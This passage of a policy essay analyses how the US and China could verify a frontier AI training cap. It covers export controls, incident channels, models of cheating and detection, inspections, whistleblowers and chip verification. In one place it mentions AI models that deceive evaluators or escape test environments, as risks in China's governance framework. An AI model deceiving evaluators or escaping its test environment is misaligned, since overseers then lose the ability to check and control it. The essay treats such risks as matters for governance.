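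**Export controls during talks.** On 14 May, the day Xi welcomed Trump to Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called it "inexplicably ill-timed". Anthropic does not speak for the US government, but the government's timing was no better. On 12 November, the state-run China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) argued that Washington's words and deeds were at odds because it promoted cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

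Four days later, the Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, with an exemption for US-based companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

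These controls broke no promise. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Phoenix TV's *美方在中美经贸磋商提出AI安全通报机制 中方学者称技术可行但需对等原则* (2026). The controls are therefore weak evidence that Washington breaks its word, but fairly good evidence that it wants to keep China behind. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also sees that aim, writing that certain countries use "national security" as a pretext for blocking others' access to advanced technology, according to UDN's *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*. A government that wants to keep China behind has a motive to exit a pledge openly.

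After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian argued that the new incident channel could not rest on verbal promises. Its *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to those who fail to report. By that standard, the White House accord that American companies signed two days earlier is worth little, since it has no legal force.

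Beijing falls short of the same standard. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, as technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

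**Secret programmes.** Chinese officials increasingly worry that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos model against China, according to Bloomberg's sources. The account Yuyuan Tantian has also pointed to the company's links with American intelligence. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国*, it noted that two of three threat-intelligence jobs at Anthropic favoured people who spoke Mandarin or Russian, had worked in government or military intelligence and held top-secret clearance. A company under attack by foreign hackers has innocent reasons to hire such people. But the job advertisements make it easier for a suspicious reader in Beijing to imagine a hidden training project, even though they don't reveal one.

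Werbach doubts that either country would give up AI tools for cyberattacks or for recruiting spies. A pledge covering such tools would therefore deserve less trust than one about accidents, whichever country made it.

The distrust extends to people who build Chinese models. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly. Liu expects AI to overtake him at his own work, yet feels he has no choice but to join what he calls a cruel arms race. If many of his colleagues agree, they might see a cap as favoring Anthropic, which would make the cap harder for Beijing to enforce.

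Most of these complaints come from Chinese state media or from scholars speaking to them. A government preparing to negotiate has good reason to make the other side look unreliable. But American records confirm the reversals between administrations, the timing of the chip rules and the voluntary nature of the accord. Beijing's conclusion that Washington wants to slow only its rivals goes further than this evidence supports, though the November rule makes it understandable.

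### Replies from those who want limits or smaller steps

Supporters of an AI pause complain that critics object to a unilateral pause when the proposal is for a mutual one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, presents this complaint as an imagined debate. The supporter wants the two countries to monitor each other's data centres in the same way. The two governments would agree in advance on a red line that triggers the pause and on the safety measures that would end it. Labs could keep running their existing models during the pause.

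Such monitoring would help even if Washington distrusted Beijing, because it would make silence more reassuring. But Alexander concedes that China might secretly get around an agreement, as Dodge and Hochberg expect. The imagined opponent never argues this. The supporter says only that the maths "mostly works out" and that inspections would be less intrusive than for nuclear weapons, which will not persuade anyone who thinks an undeclared site is the main danger.

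*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that an agreement needs shared self-interest more than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center suspects that Chinese leaders feel they have their own labs under control and are more worried about an accident at an American one.

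If so, Beijing has a good reason to want American restraint, but not yet a reason to restrain itself. It would have a reason to do so if it believed Washington would hold back only as long as China did. Bessent's remark on 8 September that "the Chinese won't pause" suggests each side may be waiting for the other.

The Center for American Progress also assessed whether the United States had met Beijing's demand that American companies face rules at home, and concluded that it mostly had. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced models from January 2028. Washington had restricted Anthropic's models but exempted Chinese open-weight models from its new framework for releases. The exemption is a fair answer to the charge that Washington restrains only its rivals. However, the framework is secret, and a Chinese official could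 reply that one state's audits, which are more than a year away, are not a national rule.

One of the think tank's proposals requires almost no trust. Both countries would publish their research on keeping AI under human control. If only the Americans did so, Chinese labs might still use the results to make their models safer, which would benefit the United States too. A cap on training requires more trust, because the side that complies alone gives up part of its lead.

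In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose cooperation that depends even less on trust. Experts from the two governments would exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, without bargaining over limits. Each country would take "parallel" steps that it considers wise anyway. Their example is the 2024 statement in which each government, for its own reasons, affirmed human control of nuclear weapons.

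Parallel steps remove much of the incentive to cheat, because neither side gives anything up in exchange for the other's restraint. But these steps cover only what each government would do anyway, and neither is likely to limit its best labs unless the other does too. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this, but think red lines and release restrictions might follow once there is a minimum of trust.

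Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, also favours small steps. He told Phoenix TV that a notification system was technically feasible, but that this was the wrong time for a grand bargain on AI. He wants the two countries to discuss issues separately and on a reciprocal basis. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, likewise called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

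War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidental escalation. Such measures can be useful even if neither side would trust the other to keep to a cap, because they give each government some practice in judging whether the other does what it said it would.

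### Which acts would be costly to fake

A speech about responsible AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of a government's sincerity, because an insincere government would give it too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing is sincere. If 95 per cent of sincere governments and 90 per cent of insincere ones would give the speech, it raises the estimate only to 61 per cent. An act that 60 per cent of sincere governments but only 10 per cent of insincere ones would perform raises it to 90 per cent. If Beijing declined, the estimate should fall only to 40 per cent, since some sincere governments would also decline.

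| Act | What it would suggest | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress writes the cap into law with votes from both parties | American labs will obey, and the next president cannot simply revoke the cap | Use a classified project outside the law |
| Washington stops a leading lab's run and accepts the loss | It is both willing and able to enforce the cap | Continue the work at a government site |
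| Washington lets foreign inspectors into a classified computing site | That site is not hiding a forbidden run | Build another site |
| Beijing lets independent evaluators work inside labs during training | Those labs are probably complying | Train the model elsewhere |
| Beijing reports a serious accident before foreigners discover it | It will share bad news | Report only minor accidents |
| Beijing publicly punishes a lab | It can enforce the cap | Punish a scapegoat |

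A statute should impress Beijing most, because Beijing's main reason to doubt an American pledge is whether the US can enforce it. Passing a statute would take months of public argument and give labs a chance to fight it, so a government that meant to cheat would probably prefer a quick executive order. But a statute would do little to ease fears of a classified project. Beijing would need to see inside a government site, and the president would have to overcome strong resistance from his own security agencies to allow that.

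A new Chinese regulation should reassure Washington less than outside evaluators would, because Beijing can issue a regulation quickly and quietly exempt a favoured lab. Zhao noted that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a lab during development. Evaluators with that access would make a secret training run riskier for the lab.

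The incident channel could provide an earlier test. Its value depends on whether the two governments define an "incident" and specify who answers at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology specialist Paul Triolo said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government might stay silent for fear of giving away secrets, even if it had done nothing wrong.

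If one of China's AI agents broke into an American hospital's computers and China reported it before the hospital noticed, Washington should trust China's pledge considerably more. The same report would be much weaker evidence if it came a week after an American newspaper published the story. Beijing should judge American reports the same way. OpenAI's notice to Australia, which came after an 84-day delay, would have given Beijing little reason to trust the American pledge more.

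In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries applied such rules, each government could also check whether the other delayed a popular product that failed its tests. Such a delay would be hard to fake, but it would reveal nothing about models that labs never release.

Each side should also give less weight to older evidence as circumstances change. Washington should reassess China's pledge when the first Chinese lab has enough chips to break the cap, and Beijing should reassess the American one after each US presidential election.

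## Which combination of transparency and enforcement would keep restraint stable

A restraint pledge could collapse even if both governments signed it in good faith. Cheating might become more tempting as AI improved, or one lab's disobedience might lead the other government to withdraw.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model the temptation to cheat. An agreement could give rivals the same balance of power as an arms race for less money, yet they seldom make one. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Their model treats each country as a single decision-maker, so every breach in it is deliberate.

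### How much detection a deal needs

In the basic version, one country might arm in secret while the other watches. To apply it to a training cap, let China be the country that might cheat and the United States the one that watches, though the roles could be reversed. The forbidden weapon is an AI system trained beyond the cap. Time runs in short periods, say quarters, and in each quarter the two countries divide disputed benefits worth 1 in total. A deal without inspections can hold if:

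δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the weight a country gives to the next quarter compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one quarter of secret work succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the United States detects a quarter of secret work that has not succeeded.
- S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race.
- k is what a quarter of secret work costs China.
- W is what China could expect from then on if the work succeeded.
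- V is what China could expect if the deal collapsed before that.

The left side is China's expected loss from a quarter of cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The United States can offer China up to S, the saving, as a reward for complying. China loses that reward if the United States detects the work. It also loses the reward if the work succeeds, because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone would notice a success.

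With the illustrative values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 8, the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.66, and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal holds if τ is at least 0.47 ÷ 1.71, or about 27 per cent a quarter.

| Change to the starting values | Detection needed each quarter |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Success is worth more (W − V = 12) | 50% |
| Secret work succeeds faster (λ = 0.2) | 68% |
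| An arms race would waste more (S = 3) | 15% |

The 30 per cent chance of discovery assumed earlier for China would be just enough in the first row, but far too little if a single forbidden system could give China a decisive lead. Leaders who think the winner of the AI race wins everything are assuming a very large W − V, so they should demand much better detection. The required chance of discovery is probably higher than in the table, because a lab could use a forbidden system for months without anyone noticing.

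The terms of a deal can make cheating less valuable. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. A cap that left both countries with powerful AI would have the same advantage over a complete ban.

In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both countries arm and watch each other. Suppose that both face the starting values above and would save 4 between them. A deal can then hold if:

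3.8 ≥ 0.66 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9τ(US)) + 0.66 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9τ(China))

A 27 per cent chance of detecting cheating on each side is just enough to keep restraint stable. If American cheating had an 80 per cent chance of detection, a chance of about 13 per cent would be enough for Chinese cheating. A very open United States needs little reward to keep it honest, which leaves more of the savings to reward China. American openness could therefore make up for some Chinese secrecy. But China would have to receive almost four-fifths of the savings, perhaps as concessions on chips or tariffs, and Congress would be unlikely to accept that.

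### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

If spying and satellites don't detect enough, China could admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice inspectors see other things too, and the United States might use what they learned. A deal with inspections must therefore also meet a security requirement:

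1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

X is what the United States could expect to get if it turned on China while its inspectors still had access. The left side adds this quarter's benefits to what each country could get by leaving the deal, the United States by exploiting its new knowledge and China by expelling the inspectors and starting the forbidden work. The right side is the total value the two countries could divide, now and later, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. If the left side is larger, no division of that value will keep both countries in the deal.

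Suppose each country could expect 9 from an open arms race and China could expect 17 if its secret work succeeded. With the other starting values unchanged, X can be at most about 10.3, so inspections could improve the American position by about a seventh before Beijing had good reason to keep the inspectors out.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of this problem. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made it look guilty, which contributed to the 2003 war.

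The danger of an inspection depends on which other secrets the site holds. Coe and Vaynman expect less danger for a country that has a free press and whose inspected sites belong to civilian companies, since outsiders already know much about it. By that standard, American labs should be easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones, but a lab keeps its most valuable secrets, the parameters and training methods, on the computers that inspectors would want to examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the US drug industry also feared for its trade secrets when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The paper suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking a random sample of chips for signs of tampering with remote monitoring.

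A cap on compute suits limited inspections, because inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without reading any code. Enforcing a ban on unsupervised AI research would require far more intrusive inspections, because the internal records inspectors needed would also show how the lab builds its models.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's labs, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The labs already keep most of these records, so no new technology is necessary. The inspections would expose the labs' secrets, but Choussat and Khoja think this would matter little, because employees change jobs and foreign governments can steal what they want.

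Theft weakens the case for secrecy, but a thief gets pieces of a method, often late, and risks arrest. An inspector with permanent access could learn the whole method while it was still new. That would raise X, perhaps beyond what either government could accept.

Cryptography might reduce the danger. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party while keeping the data hidden. A lab could in principle prove that a run stayed under the cap without revealing anything else. Inspectors would still need to know that the lab had declared all its computers.

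### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A deal that meets both requirements at first may fail later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which one country starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because four-fifths of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after two years would catch up in only 5.7 months.

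Let *w* be the number of months in which a country can still respond to a secret advance. The rate of monitoring that deters cheating, in expected discoveries per month, is:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)] ÷ *w*

*T* is the payoff from cheating without a response, *C* the payoff from mutual restraint and *R* the payoff from an open race. Gan sets them at 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0. With 12 months to respond, *m* must be about 0.032 for a rational government to see no profit in cheating, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

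As the response time shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's main example, it costs more than restraint is worth from month 19 of a planned three-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the deal last until about month 32, while doubling it would prevent the deal from starting. Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts. More generally, inspectors who are fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the third, even if neither country has cheated. A limit on new chips would make the response time shrink more slowly.

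Rivals with similar resources have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would be sustainable in Gan's example. American chip controls may therefore make a pause easier to keep, although they give Beijing a reason to refuse one.

Gan considers only the money spent on monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman treat that expense as negligible and consider the secrets that monitoring reveals. An AI agreement would probably have both problems.

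### When a disobedient lab ends the deal

Neither model includes labs that disobey their governments. Suppose that an American lab exceeds the cap against Washington's wishes in 5 per cent of quarters, and that Beijing leaves the deal as soon as it detects a breach. If Beijing detects 80 per cent of breaches, the deal has a 4 per cent chance of ending each quarter and lasts 25 quarters on average. If it detects 20 per cent, the deal lasts 100 quarters on average. The table adds two ways to make an open country's deal last longer. All the numbers are illustrative.

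| Case | Chance of ending each quarter | Average life | Unnoticed breaches in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival discovers 80% of breaches | 4% | 25 quarters | 0.25 |
| Rival discovers 20% | 1% | 100 quarters | 4 |
| Rival discovers 80%, but accepts a correction in three cases out of four | 1% | 100 quarters | 1 |
| Rival discovers 80%, and labs breach in only 1% of quarters | 0.8% | 125 quarters | 0.25 |

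Transparency without enforcement makes the deal fragile. The secretive country in the second row keeps its deal four times as long as the open country in the first, but only because its rival misses most of the breaches. The open country's deal can last as long if its rival treats disobedience by a lab differently from cheating by the government, or longer if the open country gets its labs to obey.

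Political scientists disagree about how to respond to violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally mean to keep their treaties. In their view, most violations come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They considered punishment burdensome and rarely effective, so they recommended that the other parties ask for explanations, clarify the rules and offer help.

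George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little more of governments than they would have done anyway. An agreement that requires real sacrifice creates a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs punishments severe enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

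A training cap that held back the best labs would demand a real sacrifice, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warn that such agreements need the threat of punishment to hold. That warning applies to a government that chooses to exceed the cap. When a government has lost control of a lab, help makes more sense than punishment. But as Putnam warned, a government can disguise a deliberate violation as an involuntary one.

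The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can use both help and pressure. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not stop making ozone-destroying gases on time. The other members offered assistance but restricted Russia's exports of them. Foreign donors later helped pay for closing the factories, and production of the main gases ended in 2000.

An AI agreement could apply the same idea by judging what a government does after a breach, which is easier to see than its motive. The government might have two weeks to stop the training run and put the parameters under joint seal. If it failed, the other side could do an equally large run. A government that had secretly ordered the breach would then lose most of the benefit, though its engineers would keep what they had learned. Repeated breaches should bring stronger penalties, even if the government called them accidents and corrected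 each one.

This arrangement would depend on enforcement. If an American court suspended the order to stop, two weeks could easily pass while the US government was still trying in good faith to comply with the agreement.

### Nuclear power as a precedent

The United States already combines transparency and enforcement in nuclear power. Companies need a federal licence to operate a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order one to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and neither reactor restarted until 1989. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. It publishes most of their reports.

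An AI licence would be harder to run than a reactor licence, because AI models change faster than reactors and can be copied onto other computers. The US government also controlled nuclear technology before it let private companies in, whereas Congress would be imposing AI licences on powerful companies that already exist.

China opens some of its nuclear industry to outside review, so one-party rule evidently does not prevent foreign inspections of important technical sites. China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 1989, lets the agency choose civilian plants to inspect from a list that China supplies. China also invited foreign experts to review its nuclear safety regulator in 2010 and 2016.

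But because China is a recognised nuclear weapon state, these inspections are voluntary, and its military sites are off limits. The US has a similar agreement that excludes activities of direct importance to national security. China also stopped making voluntary reports to the IAEA on its civilian plutonium stocks after its declaration for 2016. Both countries accept inspections at civilian plants, where neither expects the other to hide weapons work. An AI agreement with the same exclusions would leave out the classified projects that worry the other side most.

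### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors could already count chips and visit data centres, but they have no proven way to confirm what the chips are doing without seeing a lab's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months:

| Approach | How it would work | Readiness |
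|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep secure records of their work | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | Possible to add to existing chips, but needs more development |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | As above, and needs computers that both sides trust |
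| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Needs little preparation; depends on whether people can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | In use already; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think each approach could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance, but they expect that a determined government could get around the chip-based ones for now.

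In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise judged that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in under two years. Physical inspections could start at once, so a government in a hurry could accept more intrusive access instead of waiting for better technology.

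Engineers have since started building verification systems. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes network taps for existing data centres. Each side would rerun parts of the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two would then compare results. The engineering firm Amodo is testing a similar system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a project at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These trials are useful, but far smaller in scale than verifying a cluster of 100,000 chips whose owner may want to deceive the inspectors.

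Location checks may come sooner. Trusted servers can time a chip's replies to estimate how far away it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods on exported chips before an international agreement requires them. However, Nvidia's withdrawal of the H200 leaves fewer new American chips in China to try them on.

Undeclared computers are the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It expects the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed to break a limit falls. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It knows which companies own far more chips than that, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have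 no known owner. Tracking new chips is more promising because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only what is technically possible, not the politics or what happens after inspectors find a violation.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also points out that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could measure neutrons to tell one type of missile from another, but no measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a bigger problem for a ban on dangerous abilities than for a cap on compute, which inspectors could at least try to measure. Limits on research are even harder to verify because, according to Scher, about half the new methods behind two well-known AI models needed so little compute that no known technique could reliably detect such work.

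### Four ways to combine them

The two governments could keep the present arrangement, add American licensing, add Chinese inspection or protected whistleblowers, or combine all these measures with chip verification. The table applies the earlier comparison, which uses invented figures, to each option. The comparison assumes that both governments stay willing to comply with a probability of 80 per cent and that the United States can run secret state projects. Licensing raises American enforceability from 70 to 95 per cent. Inspection or protected whistleblowers raise the chance of discovering a Chinese breach from 30 per cent to 60 per cent if Beijing ordered it, and to 90 per cent if a lab disobeyed. With all the measures combined, each country has an 80 per cent chance of discovering a breach the other government ordered and a 90 per cent chance of discovering one by a disobedient lab.

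| Combination | US: any breach | US: hidden breach | China: any breach | China: hidden breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 44% | 16.4% | 24% | 16.8% |
| American licensing added | 24% | 14.4% | 24% | 16.8% |
| Chinese inspection or whistleblowers added | 44% | 16.4% | 24% | 8.4% |
| Both, with chip-based verification | 24% | 4.4% | 24% | 4.4% |

The present arrangement prevents none of the important breaches. An American lab could defy Washington, and either government could run a secret project. Labs and security agencies have little to object to, because the arrangement requires no new laws or inspectors, but neither government can safely promise much under it. A promise might hold if it required little, such as staying under a cap that no Chinese lab can yet reach, but it would become fragile once labs could exceed the cap and wanted to.

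American licensing would mainly prevent breaches by disobedient labs. Congress would require a licence for any training run above a set size, including runs for internal models, and inspectors would work at the largest data centres. This would make the deal less fragile and let Washington promise more confidently to stop a run within two weeks. But licensing hardly reduces the table's estimate of the chance of a hidden American breach, because most of that danger comes from projects the government itself orders. It also wouldn't stop secret Chinese projects.

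Licensing would cause delays and paperwork, which large labs could bear more easily than small ones. The labs would probably fight strict limits, and the Trump White House has opposed much weaker rules. Sceptics of China would complain that America had restricted its own labs while Chinese compliance remained hard to check. Congress could partly address that complaint by letting the cap lapse if China had not agreed to inspections by a certain date.

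Inspections in China would address Washington's main fear. Foreign inspectors could count chips at declared data centres and interview staff without reading all of a lab's code. Uninspected military sites and disobedient American labs would remain a danger. China's security services would probably object most, since inspectors might learn about much more than AI. Beijing would also demand equal access to American sites, which American labs and the Pentagon would oppose.

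Relying on protected whistleblowers would require less access. Scher suggests offering them rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum for themselves and their families. He cites a US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If 200 people knew of a forbidden run and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of talking within three months, the chance of a leak in that time would be 18 per cent. Tripling each person's chance to 0.3 per cent would raise the chance of a leak to about 45 per cent.

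Washington could offer Chinese whistleblowers asylum and money without Beijing's consent, but Beijing would regard this as recruiting spies, and relatives who stayed in China might suffer. A confidential channel to a joint US-Chinese body would be easier for Beijing to accept, but employees would have less reason to trust it. Whistleblowers would be least useful for exposing a small military project with carefully chosen staff.

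Combining both sets of measures with chip-based verification would leave the fewest hidden breaches. The remaining danger would be small undeclared sites and better methods that let labs do more with their permitted computing. The chance of any breach stays at 24 per cent in the table only because both governments' willingness to comply is fixed at 80 per cent, and better detection would probably raise that willingness.

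*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how far such a regime might go. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the illustrative cap used here, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the governing council, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

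Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI abilities and America's lead, risk leaking secrets, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is small would find the drawbacks far too great. Labs, chipmakers and both countries' security agencies would have reason to object. Congress would have to allow more intrusive inspections than it did for chemical weapons.

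Staff would also be scarce. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons, but warns that the existing body's seven-year limit on employment drives out experienced people. Inspectors would also have to keep revising their procedures, because AI changes within 6 to 24 months. Asia Society thinks limited bureaucratic capacity may limit even the current dialogue before mistrust does.

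The governments could start with the measures that are ready. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare for verification. Experts could first agree on how to count chips and test the equipment at one civilian data centre in each country, while Congress considered a licensing law. Chip-based checks would follow once they had survived serious attempts to defeat them.

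Political timing could matter as much as technical readiness. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. Rivals that already expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. By that argument, a new Congress or president could open the way to a deal as well as threaten one.

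Even the strongest combination would not stop a government from openly leaving the agreement. A notice period would help only if it lasted longer than the other side needed to resume its own work. Gan's model implies that the negotiators would have to review the length of that period as computing power grew.
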